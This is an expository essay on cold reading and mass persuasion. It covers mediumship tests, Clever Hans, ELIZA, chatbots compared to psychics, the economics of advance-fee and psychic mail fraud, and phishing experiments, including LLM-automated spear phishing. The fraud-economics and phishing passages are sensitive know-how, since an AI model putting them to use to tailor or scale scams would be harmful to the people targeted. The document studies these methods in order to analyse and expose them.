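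Gary Schwartz and his colleagues revived this kind of research with two widely reported experiments in 2001. In the first, a woman who had lost more than six people in ten years sat behind an opaque screen while five well-known mediums gave her readings. Two of them also read for a second woman. The mediums could ask yes-or-no questions, which the sitter answered aloud. Months later, the two women gave the top mark for accuracy to 83% and 77% of the statements. In the second experiment, the first woman sat six feet behind two of the mediums. She was silent at first and later answered yes or no. She rated 82% of their statements definitely correct. For comparison, 68 students looked at her photograph and tried to answer 70 questions based on the first set of readings, getting 36% right on average.

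Wiseman and O'Keeffe (2001), in *A Critique of Schwartz et al.'s After-Death Communication Studies*, object that the medium could still get feedback from the sitter despite the screen between them. A sitter's voice reveals her sex and rough age. A tearful yes to a question about a man suggests a father or a son, while a flat yes suggests an uncle she hardly knew, so a spoken yes can carry more than 1 bit of information. The sitters also knew that the readings were for them, and they rated them generously. For example, when a medium said that one sitter's father spoke of the loss of a child, the sitter agreed, and she agreed again when the medium changed this to two losses and then to three.

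The students' 36% is not a fair baseline either, because their task was harder than the sitter's. When a medium said that the sitter's son was good with his hands, she only had to remember a model aeroplane to agree, while the students had to answer "who was good with his hands?" and say that it was the son. Wiseman and O'Keeffe add that statements that sound specific are often true of many people. In a survey of more than 6,000 people by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, over a third said they had a scar on their left knee, and over a quarter said they had someone in the family called Jack.

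The remedy is blind judging, in which each sitter rates her own reading alongside other people's without knowing which is hers. A general statement then gives her own reading no advantage, because she will accept it wherever it appears. O'Keeffe and Wiseman (2005) used this method in *Testing alleged mediumship*, and O'Keeffe's doctoral thesis, *Assessing the Content of Advice from Practitioners Claiming Paranormal Ability* (2004), describes the procedure in detail. Five mediums certified by a spiritualist union each gave five readings, one for each of five men aged 25 to 30. The medium and sitter were in separate soundproofed rooms, and the experimenter with the medium did not know who the sitter was. The order of the sitters changed from day to day, so that a remark about the morning could not identify anyone. Each man then rated 1,165 statements from all 25 readings on a seven-point scale.

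If the mediums had known anything about the sitters, the men should have rated their own readings higher than those meant for the other men. Their ratings of their own readings totalled 4,130, slightly below the average of about 4,238 expected if readings were matched to sitters at random (p = 0.7). None of the five mediums individually did significantly better than chance. Only one of the 25 readings got its highest total from the man it was meant for, when chance would produce about five. Jarrett (2005) notes in *Testing mediums* that the statements that scored well with everybody tended to be general.

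However, the test was small and could have missed a weak effect. Men in their late twenties may also have had fewer dead relatives to recognise than Schwartz's sitters did.

Other researchers report positive results under blinded conditions. Archie Roy and Tricia Robertson had mediums speak over a loudspeaker to an audience in another room. Neither the medium nor the audience knew which person the reading was for. According to O'Keeffe's thesis, the intended recipients still accepted more of the statements than other people did. O'Keeffe objects that audience members could see one another, which may have affected what they accepted. For instance, if everyone else in the room has long hair, a remark about short hair points to one person.

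Julie Beischel and her colleagues tried to close such gaps by keeping the medium, the sitter who rates the readings and the experimenters uninformed. *Anomalous Information Reception by Research Mediums Demonstrated Using a Novel Triple-Blind Protocol* (2007) reports that sitters rated the intended readings significantly higher than control readings (p = 0.007). *Anomalous information reception by research mediums under blinded conditions II* (2015) extended the work to 20 mediums and 86 telephone readings. In 58 cases, sitters chose between their own reading and a decoy, and picked their own more often than chance would predict (p = 0.01). That p-value implies about 38 correct choices, or roughly two-thirds.

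A meta-analysis of 18 experiments from 2001 to 2019 found a similar combined result, 0.18 above chance (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.25). By the usual convention for this measure, that is equivalent to picking the right one of two readings 68% of the time. The result also passed two tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive findings. However, *Controlled Experiments involving Anomalous Information Reception with Mediums* (Silva and Moreira-Almeida, 2023) describes the results of recent studies as conflicting.

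Luck alone is a poor explanation for a pooled figure that far above chance. But pooling can't remove a flaw that several experiments share, and tests can easily miss publication bias when there are only 18 experiments. The 2015 paper concludes that a "non-local source" is the most likely explanation because its design eliminated the normal ones. That conclusion depends on the assumption that nobody overlooked a leak, and researchers in this field have overlooked flaws before. In 1919 James Hyslop calculated enormous odds in favour of a medium by multiplying the probabilities of her statements together, which wrongly treated related facts, such as being married and having children, as independent. A 1948 method removed several earlier biases but still allowed a sitter with a morning appointment to recognise a remark about the morning. An unnoticed flaw remains a more plausible explanation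 than messages from the dead, although nobody seems to have identified one that accounts for all the positive results.

### What the tests say about cold reading

If a medium succeeds without any contact with the sitter, live feedback can't be the reason. Failure without contact is weaker evidence that she normally relies on feedback. The mediums in O'Keeffe and Wiseman's study failed, but the study removed the sitters' appearance, voices and reactions, as well as their knowledge of whose reading was whose. Any of these might explain mediums' successes in ordinary sittings.

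Blackmore's 1983 test of tarot readings has the same difficulty. According to O'Keeffe's thesis, Blackmore's subjects gave face-to-face readings high marks for accuracy, but couldn't pick out their own from a sample and tended to choose the most general ones. The high marks could have come from feedback during the reading or from knowing that the reading was theirs. Schwartz's second experiment might have helped separate these explanations, because the sitter was silent in one part and answered questions in the other, but the 82% covers both parts. A better experiment would have the same mediums read for some sitters who react and others who don't, remove the sitters' answers from the transcripts, and have every sitter judge the transcripts blind. The difference in accuracy between the two groups would measure what live feedback adds.

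Some clients are sure that cold reading can't explain what they heard. Hyman once gave readings to two women for a television programme, and both declared him 100% accurate. When he explained how he had done it, they agreed that he could have picked up clues and made educated guesses, but insisted that he had been too accurate for that to be the whole story. Hyman knew that he had no psychic powers, so their certainty shows that clients are poor judges of whether cold reading can explain a reading.

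Roe and Roxburgh object, more convincingly, that sceptics use "cold reading" as a vague label for any impressive performance and overestimate what the basic techniques can achieve. If the term covers stock phrases, face-watching, fishing and advance research alike, applying it to a successful reading doesn't explain how the medium did it. A useful explanation has to name a technique that could have produced the information. Watching a sitter's face, for example, can't by itself supply her dead brother's name. The medium might have researched it, fished for it or tried enough names. Roe and Roxburgh mention a medium who offered her audience 72 different first names in a single show.

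## Responding to cues without understanding them

A cold reader uses a good deal of knowledge about people to interpret a client's reactions. Hans, a horse in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century, had almost no such knowledge, but by responding to people's reactions he convinced many of them that he could do arithmetic.

### Clever Hans

Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught the horse to count, read, spell, add, use a calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans answered most questions by tapping his right forefoot. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Pfungst reports the experiments that explained these answers.

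Pfungst compared how the horse Hans responded when the questioner knew the answer and when he did not. In the arithmetic test, von Osten whispered one number in Hans's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could know the sum. They then repeated each problem with both men knowing the answer.

| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when he did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tapping the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
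| Finding a written word | 100% of 14 | 0% of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 94% of 31 | 10% of 31 |

In a spelling test, Hans had to indicate letters by their position in a table. Pfungst knew only where "a" and "s" were, and Hans got only those two letters right. In another test, Hans gave the correct day of the week for four of 14 dates that the questioner hadn't worked out, but the horse's keeper was present and happened to know those four. In tests of mediums, a bystander who knows the answers can give them away in the same way.

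Hans also had to see the questioner. When he wore large blinders, he answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Von Osten had at first allowed only small blinders, which Hans may have been able to see past. In 39 of 108 trials with these, Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. Von Osten counted these trials as unseen, which raised Hans's score for unseen trials from 24% to about 53% and made it seem that he didn't need to see the questioner.

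The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. They grew tense as the taps approached the number they expected. When he reached it, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Most questioners did not know they were doing this. Pfungst later found that these jerks were rarely as large as a millimetre, yet Hans responded to them accurately from up to three and a half metres away.

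Two observers with stopwatches tried to confirm that the questioner's head moved before the horse's hoof. Their results for von Osten were mixed, because his movements were the smallest and hardest to see. Pfungst got better evidence by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He could also start Hans tapping without asking anything, just by stooping to write a note.

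Von Osten seems to have been sincere. He thought that Hans could hear questions he only spoke inwardly, and his experiments seemed to confirm it. When he covered the horse's ears or otherwise blocked the sound, 95% of the answers were wrong. When he left a gap for the sound, all 28 answers were right. Pfungst repeated the experiments and found that Hans was sometimes right even when he supposedly couldn't hear. He attributed von Osten's results to autosuggestion. Presumably von Osten expected the horse to fail in one condition and succeed in the other, and moved his head accordingly. Hans could then confirm the false theory by responding to those movements, without knowing about the theory.

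### How little Hans needed

If the answer is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, a correct answer requires log<sub>2</sub> 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, slightly more than three yes-or-no answers can provide. Hans got all of this information from the timing of a single kind of movement. Each tap was in effect a guess, and he kept tapping as long as the questioner's head stayed bent.

Hans followed a simple rule, tapping while the questioner's head was down and stopping when it jerked up. The questioner counted the taps and compared the count with the right answer, so Hans didn't need to understand numbers or what the questioner believed or wanted. He did need to know which movements mattered. Pfungst found that upward movements of the head or arm stopped him, while sideways movements had no effect. Hans had learned which cue came before the carrots von Osten gave him as a reward.

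This training also worked with other people. Pfungst played the part of the horse in his laboratory with 25 men, women and children, and all but two made the same involuntary movements. One of the two was a scientist who had repeatedly tried to question Hans and never got an answer. Hans therefore depended on a common tendency for people's muscles to relax when they stop concentrating. His habit of stopping at an upward jerk amounts to a tiny implicit model of people in general. He had no model of arithmetic, so although he changed what people believed about him, he could only give them answers they already had.

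### Muscle reading

Stage performers have exploited similar movements since the 1870s, when the neurologist George Beard coined the term "muscle reading" for J. Randall Brown's act. In a typical performance, an audience member who knows where an object is hidden acts as a guide, holding the performer's hand or wrist and thinking hard about the hiding place. Without meaning to, the guide resists slightly when the performer moves in the wrong direction and yields when the direction is right. The performer only has to keep turning towards the side with less resistance.

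Like Hans, the performer can find the object without knowing anything about the room or the guide. But he usually knows, as Hans did not, that the guide is giving him cues, so he can try a false turn to see how the guide's arm responds. He still can't find an object if the guide doesn't know where it is.

Accounts of stage acts rarely include the failures, but Pfungst measured his success rate at something close to muscle reading, done without touch. He asked 12 people to concentrate on one of four or six ideas, such as "up", "left" or "yes", and guessed which it was from small movements of their heads and eyes. He was right in 73% of 350 trials, compared with the 17% to 25% expected from blind guessing.

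In a further experiment, Pfungst's own behaviour changed the cues he was reading. A woman thought of one of four abstract German words at a time, and Pfungst made a different arm movement for each. He guessed correctly in 10 of the first 20 trials, 8 of the next 10 and 19 of the last 20. She had begun to make a distinct head movement for each word, and she noticed only a few of the largest. Pfungst may also have become better at reading her. But another person, who naturally looked left when he thought of "left", began to look up instead within a few trials after Pfungst responded to that thought by raising his arm. Feedback can therefore make a person easier to read, even if that person thinks the other's gestures are meaningless.

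### ELIZA's rules

A computer program can respond to words much as Hans responded to movements. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, often called the first chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explains how the program produced its replies using keywords and rules from a separate script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' statements back to them.

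Suppose a user types "My landlord ignores me". ELIZA scans the sentence for keywords and bases its reply on the highest-ranking one, which here is "my". It swaps "my" for "your" and "me" for "you", then compares the result with a list of templates for that keyword. One template matches any sentence containing "your", and its rule puts "Why do you say your" in front of the words that follow. ELIZA then prints "Why do you say your landlord ignores you?" The rule would work just as well on a complaint about something else. If the same template matches again later, ELIZA uses the next rule in the template's list, so it doesn't keep repeating itself.

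The user now types "Everybody ignores me". The word "everybody" has a high rank in the script because Weizenbaum thought people who say it usually have someone specific in mind. The reply is "Who in particular are you thinking of?"

Next the user types "Rents keep rising", which contains no keyword. ELIZA can give a stock reply such as "Please go on", or it can return to an earlier topic. When "my" was the main keyword in an earlier sentence, the program stored a reworded copy, so it may now print "Earlier you said your landlord ignores you". The user will probably think that ELIZA has connected the rent with the landlord, but it would have printed the same line after any other sentence without a keyword.

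The psychiatric setting made such replies easier to accept. *ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) quotes Weizenbaum's explanation that a psychiatrist can ask a patient about San Francisco's fishing fleet without seeming ignorant, because the patient assumes there is a reason for the question. But Weizenbaum thought that if the replies became too hard to explain, the user would eventually stop thinking the other party was clever.

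### What ELIZA lacks and what it contains

ELIZA had no facts about landlords or rent, and in 1966 its largest script had only about 50 keywords. Its only record of the user was the sentences it stored, and it never used those to predict anything, so in that sense it had no model of the individual.

The general procedure needs no information about people either. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) trained neural networks to imitate ELIZA on artificial conversations whose "words" were random letters. The networks soon learned to pick the right rule nearly every time, though they had more trouble copying long passages exactly and recalling earlier topics.

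ELIZA's only information about people was in its script, which Weizenbaum loosely calls a model of certain aspects of the world. The rule for "everybody" is a hypothesis about what people mean, and the rule for "my" treats whatever users call their own as worth returning to. Weizenbaum wrote his understanding of conversation into these rules, and the program followed them mechanically. The DOCTOR script is therefore an implicit model of people in general, and a much richer one than Hans had.

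Weizenbaum wanted a later version of ELIZA to build a model of each user. If a user said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program should infer that he might be widowed or divorced. Eventually it should detect his contradictions and rationalisations, and Weizenbaum expected that conversations with it would often turn into arguments. A better model of the user might therefore have made ELIZA less pleasant to talk to. He also saw that users could correct the program's misunderstandings only if it revealed them, whereas the original was designed to hide them. A good cold reader avoids this problem by presenting a guess so that the client corrects it without noticing that it was wrong.

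Hyman judged in 1977 that DOCTOR was "a primitive cold reader", because it covered its ignorance with stock phrases and returned the patient's own words as apparent understanding. The comparison is fair in that both get people to talk and get credit for what those people have told them. But a cold reader also watches whether a guess has succeeded and changes course if it hasn't. ELIZA's next reply depends on what the user types, but the program doesn't measure whether its last reply pleased or annoyed anyone, so it can't get closer to the user's problem the way a cold reader or a muscle reader gets closer to a target. It doesn't need to, because it mostly asks questions and so makes very few claims that could be false.

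Hyman writes that many patients refused to believe they were dealing with a program. Weizenbaum's paper says only that some subjects were very hard to convince, and neither gives a count. Lane and colleagues recovered an early version of the code, which ran again in December 2024. The archive also held many unpublished conversations, and Weizenbaum had edited a good number of them by hand, so the famous examples may not be typical.

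### Do chatbots work like psychics?

In 2023 the software developer Baldur Bjarnason argued that modern chatbots impress people the same way psychics do. In his account, sceptics mostly stay away, and hype leads everyone else to expect intelligence. The chatbot then gives statistically likely replies that seem tailored to the user. Users who want to believe in it read meaning into these replies, continue the conversation and become more convinced. Bjarnason called this the "LLMentalist effect", after large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots.

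In *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "both damning and correct". He pointed to the models' blunders, invented facts and failure to check their own work. These failures are good evidence that language models are unreliable, but weaker evidence that their successes are an illusion, since something that can reason may still make mistakes.

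Bjarnason argues that chatbots have no real ability to reason and that the intelligence is in the user's mind. Pfungst's method suggests a way to test this. If a chatbot only reflects what its users already think, it should fail when nobody knows the answer, as Hans did.

Systems built on language models have passed that test in mathematics. In 2023 Google DeepMind applied FunSearch, in which a language model writes short programs and another program scores them, to the cap set problem. The problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. In eight dimensions the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. In 2025 DeepMind's later system AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres to touch a central one in 11 dimensions, one more than the previous record. Nobody could have cued either answer, because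 nobody knew it. Both systems relied on a scoring program to pick out good proposals, so the results don't show how well a chatbot reasons in ordinary conversation. They do show that the ability isn't all in the user's mind, so Bjarnason's first claim is too sweeping, though some users in 2023 may still have mistaken a vague answer for a clever one.

Bjarnason also claims that agreeable, general replies make users feel understood, which could be true even of a chatbot with real abilities. The best recent evidence is an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, in which good news from a supposed AI felt more personal than bad news. This supports the part about agreeableness, although participants read a set of predictions rather than holding a conversation. The good and bad predictions were equally impersonal, so the experiment doesn't show that general replies work better than specific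 ones.

Another, simpler reason a user might feel understood is that modern chatbots can use the details she gives them. *Tailored to you* found that people do notice real tailoring. If a user describes a dispute with her landlord and the chatbot correctly explains which clause of her lease matters, she is right to think it has dealt with her problem, whether or not it understands her as a person.

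An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some users a reply to their own problem and others a reply written for somebody with a different problem of the same kind. The researchers would remove names and other details that would reveal the swap, and vary how agreeable the replies were. If both groups felt equally understood, Bjarnason would be right that the feeling depends little on what users had said. If the first group felt much better understood, the chatbot would be doing something that a stock reading can't.

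The experimenters would also have to choose their users at random. According to Bjarnason, people who find a chatbot unimpressive take their answer and leave, while those who are already half convinced stay to talk. If so, regular users' enthusiasm is poor evidence of how the chatbot affects everyone else, just as praise from regular clients is poor evidence of a fortune teller's effect on other people.

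## Messages sent to everyone and the people who answer

A fraudster who sends everyone the same message can't adapt it to each reader, but he can still make money if the few people it works on reply. It even helps him if sceptics lose interest before he has spent any time on them.

### Why an implausible opening can pay

In an advance-fee fraud, the sender promises the target a fortune and then asks for fees to release it. Many of these emails are hard to believe. On one website that collects them, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with this scam, and fraudsters could name a different country, since they invent the fortune anyway.

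In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the unlikely story saves the fraudster money. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but the fraudster has to correspond at length with everyone who replies, and sometimes phone them. A believable email attracts many people who later realise what is going on, or who refuse at the last moment to send money. Herley calls these people false positives. An outlandish email puts off anyone who has seen one before, looks it up or asks a sensible relative. Because the fraudster can't observe who is gullible, he uses the email to get gullible people to identify themselves by replying.

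Suppose a fraudster emails a million people, 100 of whom would eventually pay him $2,000 each, and pursuing each reply takes $20 worth of his time. These figures are invented.

| | Plausible opening | Implausible opening |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who will pay | 80 | 50 |
| Replies from people who won't | 10,000 | 500 |
| Income | $160,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of pursuing replies | $201,600 | $11,000 |
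| Result | $41,600 loss | $89,000 profit |

The implausible opening loses the scammer 30 payers, worth $60,000, but saves him about $190,000 in correspondence with people who would never pay. At these prices he breaks even if one reply in 100 leads to a payment. With the plausible opening only one in 126 does, so he loses money, compared with one in 11 with the implausible opening.

Herley's general formula for the profit is

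N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C],

where N is the number of people and d the fraction of them who would pay. G is the net gain from each payer, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay. The fraudster ends up pursuing a share t of the payers and a share f of everyone else. In the example, d is 0.0001, G is $1,980 and C is $20. The implausible opening reduces t from 0.8 to 0.5, but it reduces f from about 0.01 to 0.0005. When payers are this rare, almost everybody is a potential false positive, so the second change matters more.

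People who would pay a fraudster are also safer when there are fewer of them. In one of Herley's calculations, a success earns nine times what a failure costs, and the fraudster can tell a random payer from a random non-payer 90% of the time. If 10% of people would pay, he does best by pursuing 82% of those payers. If only 1% would pay, he should pursue just 34% of them, because finding the rest would cost more than they are worth. He could earn more by getting better at recognising payers, but learning to do so takes many examples, and payers are hard to find. An email that gets likely payers to identify themselves by replying avoids this problem.

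The example depends most on the assumption that the implausible opening puts off 95% of the non-payers who would have replied but only 38% of the payers. If it put off both groups equally, the fraudster would still lose money, only less of it. The example also assumes that emails are free to send, that every fruitless reply costs the same and that the fraudster pursues each one to the end. If he can spot non-payers early in the conversation, he has less need for an implausible opening.

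Herley's argument is an economic deduction, and he doesn't report an experiment in which fraudsters tried both kinds of opening. The share of emails that mention Nigeria fits his explanation, but it would also fit if fraudsters were copying one another's old emails. Fraudsters also don't have to understand the strategy to follow it. Absurd stories would spread anyway if the fraudsters who used them made money and were imitated, while those with believable stories wasted their time and gave up.

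### When replies cost almost nothing

The $20 in the example is mostly labour. If an AI system could handle the correspondence for 10 cents per reply, the plausible opening would earn about $159,000 and the implausible one about $100,000. The plausible opening earns more when a reply costs less than about $6.30. If Herley's argument is right, openings should become more believable as fraudsters automate their replies, and people who would have ignored the old openings should start to lose money.

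Some costs remain. Herley notes that criminals can steal bank passwords by the million but still have to recruit people to move the money. A fraudster mostly bears such costs when a target is about to pay, so they reduce his profit from each success but give him little reason to deter people who won't pay.

Some people, known as scam-baiters, answer fraudulent emails to waste the sender's time. This defence is weaker when replies cost the fraudster less to handle. At $20 a reply, 5,000 scam-baiters answering the implausible opening would cost him $100,000 and turn his $89,000 profit into an $11,000 loss. At 10 cents a reply, they would cost him $500.

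### The Maria Duval letters

One of the best-documented mass frauds used paper letters and ran for about twenty years. Patrice Runner, working through a company in Montreal, sold charms and psychic services in the name of Maria Duval, a real French psychic who had licensed her name but took no part in the mailings.

Judge Calabresi (2025) describes the business in *United States v. Runner*. Runner rented lists of people who had bought from other mail-order companies, and tended to choose people over 55 with lower incomes. Each received a letter in which "Duval" said she had had a vision about them, along with a questionnaire and a request for up to $20. Those who returned the questionnaire got a "psychic reading" of 16 to 18 pages, which a computer assembled from standard text and passages that depended on their answers. They then received offers of rituals, crystals and lucky rings, mostly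 for around $45. The business had about sixty of these follow-up mailings and kept sending them as long as the customer responded.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme* reports takings of over $175 million and over 1.3 million American victims. That averages about $135 each, or three typical purchases, but some victims paid dozens of times and lost thousands of dollars. The appeal court mentions a lower total of more than $150 million. Runner received a ten-year prison sentence, and the court upheld his conviction in July 2025.

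The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2015), from an earlier civil case, describes how the company made form letters look personal. Software inserted each recipient's name. Some letters included handwritten-looking notes that were identical apart from the name and date of birth. One letter contained a table of lucky dates and numbers that Duval had supposedly calculated for the customer, but a manager had told a contractor to fill it in using a random number generator. Other letters asked for a photograph or a few strands of hair in a sealed envelope, promising that only Duval would open it, but staff threw the envelopes away unopened. The defendants settled the civil case, so these details remain allegations, but a jury later convicted Runner of fraud over the same scheme.

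People tend to value a description more when they think someone wrote it for them, and many of Duval's customers evidently thought her letters were written for them. In three separate weeks of 2014, the company that processed the mail received about 1,500 letters addressed to Duval and other supposed psychics. Customers wrote about their debts and illnesses and begged for help. According to the 2018 indictment by the U.S. Department of Justice, staff took out the payments and threw most of the letters away. Runner's business made over $150 million while discarding most of this information, which a cold reader works hard to get from a client.

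The business did use one piece of feedback, whether the customer had paid. According to the indictment, it sent 30 to 40 follow-up letters in a six-month cycle to people who had sent money. In this closed loop, about as simple as a thermostat's, a single yes-or-no measurement determined whether the letters continued. The business relied much more on selection. The rented lists narrowed the audience, the first letter narrowed it further, and each payment identified the people most likely to pay again.

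Unlike an advance-fee fraudster, Runner had little reason to deter sceptics, because a wasted follow-up cost him only printing and postage. According to the complaint, 56 million letters had been sent since 2006 and payments reached up to $500,000 every two weeks, or at most roughly $2 per letter. That could still be profitable, since one ring cost the company $2.81 and sold for $19.

On appeal, Runner argued that everybody knows magic isn't real, so his customers got the hope, mystery and entertainment they wanted and suffered no harm. The court rejected this argument. The argument also doesn't account for who replied. If most recipients could tell that the letters were nonsense, most threw them away, and the people who sent money were disproportionately those who couldn't tell.

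### The value of a list of people who responded

Runner also rented and traded mailing lists with other fraudulent mailers. In 2016, the settlement of the government's civil case barred the defendants from using or selling their lists of people who had responded, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Permanently Shuts Down International "Psychic" Mail Fraud Scheme*.

Data on phishing suggest how much such a list could be worth. In phishing, someone impersonates a trustworthy person or organisation to obtain passwords or other sensitive information. Employers often test their staff with harmless imitations. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 such tests on 19,341 employees of an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked the link in one email clicked in the next one 20% of the time, compared with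 9% for those who had not.

Clicking might change people, partly because everyone who clicked saw a page of safety advice. After adjusting for lasting differences between employees, Hydari and colleagues estimate that a click raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They conclude that most repeat clicking reflects who the employees are. A single past response is therefore a crude but useful guide to how a person will respond again. A sender who restricted his next mailing to people who had clicked would roughly double his click rate without knowing why any of them clicked. However, people who click on a link would not necessarily send money.

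### Generic and targeted phishing

A phisher can send everyone the same email or, in spear phishing, tailor it to the recipient. *Social Phishing* (Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues, 2007) reports an early experiment on how much tailoring helps. In 2005 the researchers collected public information about Indiana University students from social networks. They then sent some students an email that seemed to come from a friend and linked to a site that asked for their university password. Other students received the same email from an invented stranger with a university address.

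Of the students who got an email from a "friend", 72% entered a valid password, compared with 16% of those who got one from a stranger. Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007) gives the counts as 349 of 487 and 15 of 94, a difference far too large to be chance. But the researchers had chosen students who revealed a lot about themselves online, and even the stranger's email had a university address that gave it some context, so neither rate applies to the general public.

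The attacker needed to know only the name of one of the target's friends, and nothing about what the target believed or wanted. The message didn't even have to make sense. Because of a coding error in a third version, students received a forwarded message that they had supposedly written themselves, but with somebody else's name on it. Of these 260 students, 53% still gave their passwords. Familiar names apparently reassured many people enough that they didn't examine the rest of the message.

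A message can also succeed by being relevant to a whole group. Jagatic and colleagues mention a test at the West Point military academy in which 400 cadets received an email from a fictitious colonel with a link about their grade report, and 80% followed the link. The sender didn't need to know anything about any particular cadet, since cadets generally care about grades and pay attention to colonels.

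Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, compared both kinds of relevance. They recruited 101 volunteers, mostly through universities, and randomly divided them into four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email, and 12% clicked the link. A second group received an email, written by human experts, that offered work on a research project. For the other two groups, an AI tool searched the web for each person, built a profile and wrote an individual email. In one of these groups, a human could correct the result. The click rates were 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the AI alone and 56% for the AI with human help.

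People usually cite this result as evidence that AI had caught up with human experts by 2024. It is also evidence about how much personal knowledge helps, because everyone in the expert group received the same email. The experts knew only that the recipients were students or researchers, whereas the AI tool had found accurate and useful information on 88% of its targets. About 40% of the survey responses in the AI groups gave personalisation as a reason for trusting the email, twice the share in the expert group, yet the click rates were almost the same.

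With about 25 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit, because the margin of error on the difference between two groups is about 28 percentage points either way. The experts may also have written a better email, which would hide the value of the AI's extra information. A cleaner test would give the same writer, human or AI, a full profile for some recipients and only a group description for others. The AI models date from 2024, and current ones may make better use of a profile.

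### Why the rates differ

| Study | Message | Outcome | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagatic and colleagues | From a stranger at the same university | Gave valid password | 16% |
| Jagatic and colleagues | From a supposed friend | Gave valid password | 72% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | Clicked | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | One expert email for the whole group | Clicked | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Individual AI-written emails | Clicked | 54% |
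| Hydari and colleagues | 17 workplace tests | Clicked | 12.5% |
| Hydari and colleagues | The tests that asked for login details | Gave login details | 3.0% |

Comparing rows from different studies is risky because both the actions measured and the people tested differ. Handing over a password is a bigger step than clicking a link, as the gap between the two rates in the workplace tests suggests. Heiding's volunteers had signed up for a study and expected targeted marketing emails, so an unexpected offer may not have seemed strange. The university employees had not volunteered, and many had already seen a page of safety advice after an earlier mistake. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025), which followed a workplace through 2024, staff received about one test email a month as well as mandatory training, so they had good reason to be wary.

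The rates also depend on how many recipients looked at the email. In the university tests that tracked this, staff opened only 35% of the messages. Only 60 of Heiding's 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their gift card within a week, and some of the others may never have checked their email. Researchers also work to get their emails past spam filters, which stop many real phishing emails.

Recent field evidence on tailoring is scarce, partly for ethical reasons. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) compared AI-written targeted emails with real phishing emails, but it asked participants how suspicious the messages seemed instead of testing whether the targets would fall for them. Such ratings do not reliably predict behaviour, as the research on charity appeals showed.

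### Knowledge per message and volume in total

In the Indiana experiment, using a friend's name made each email about 4.5 times as effective. A generic mailing would therefore need 4.5 times as many recipients to get as many passwords, which is easy if adding recipients takes no extra work. Heiding and colleagues found that researching a target and writing an individual email by hand took about 34 minutes, so a phisher could send around 14 in an eight-hour day. Even at a 72% success rate, those emails would get about 10 passwords. A generic email at the university staff's 3% rate would get as many from about 340 recipients. The comparison is rough because the rates come from different populations, but it shows why phishers who have to do their research by hand usually prefer volume.

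AI removes much of this trade-off. The tool in Heiding's experiment researched each person and wrote the email for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable with large audiences. However, their calculation counts 30 minutes of expert work for every recipient, although one expert email served the whole group. Dividing the half hour among those recipients changes the experts' result from a loss of $31 an hour to a profit of about $50, compared with $66 for the AI. These figures use US wages and the researchers' middle assumption about how many clicks lead to money. By this estimate, AI has only a modest advantage over a well-chosen message to a small, uniform group.

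AI's advantage should grow with a large and varied audience. An offer of research work that appeals to students won't interest most nurses or plumbers, and an expert would have to write a new email for each group. AI can find something relevant to each of them at almost no extra cost. Spam filters that look for known malicious text also have more trouble catching individually written emails, so tailoring may increase how many messages arrive as well as how many work.

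Sending messages to many people can't help an attacker who needs to deceive one particular person. Heiding and colleagues give the example of John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, whose email account was worth far more to the attackers than thousands of other accounts. When a target is this valuable, even a small improvement in the chance of success can justify hours of research.

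A click doesn't bring in money by itself. Heiding and colleagues had no good figures for how often a click leads to a payment, so they used rates of 0.6% to 7.9% from legitimate marketing. A stolen password may be worth something without further contact, but a fraudster who wants a stranger to send him $2,000 usually has to talk to them first.

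## Scripted conversation in confidence tricks and romance scams

A fraudster who talks to his targets has to respond to whatever they say. Few people can improvise these responses, so large frauds rely on scripts, which let people with no particular talent for persuasion do most of the talking.

### How a script covers different replies

Legitimate telephone sales show how such scripts work. Suppose a company sells repair cover for boilers. Its script has four stages: finding out whether the person owns a boiler, describing the cover, giving the price and taking payment. At each stage the caller sorts the person's reply into one of five types, such as agreement, a question or an objection to the price. For each type, the script gives an answer and the next stage. If the person rents her home, the caller apologises and hangs up. If she is interested but has a difficult question about her existing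 contract, he puts her through to a supervisor.

Such a script is a table with 20 entries, one for each combination of four stages and five types of reply. Each entry contains what the caller should say and where to go next. A call with ten replies could follow nearly ten million different sequences of reply types (5<sup>10</sup>), and the table covers all of them because its entries depend only on the current stage and the last reply. If the person mentioned earlier that her husband is ill, the script has no place for that fact, so the caller must remember it or write it down.

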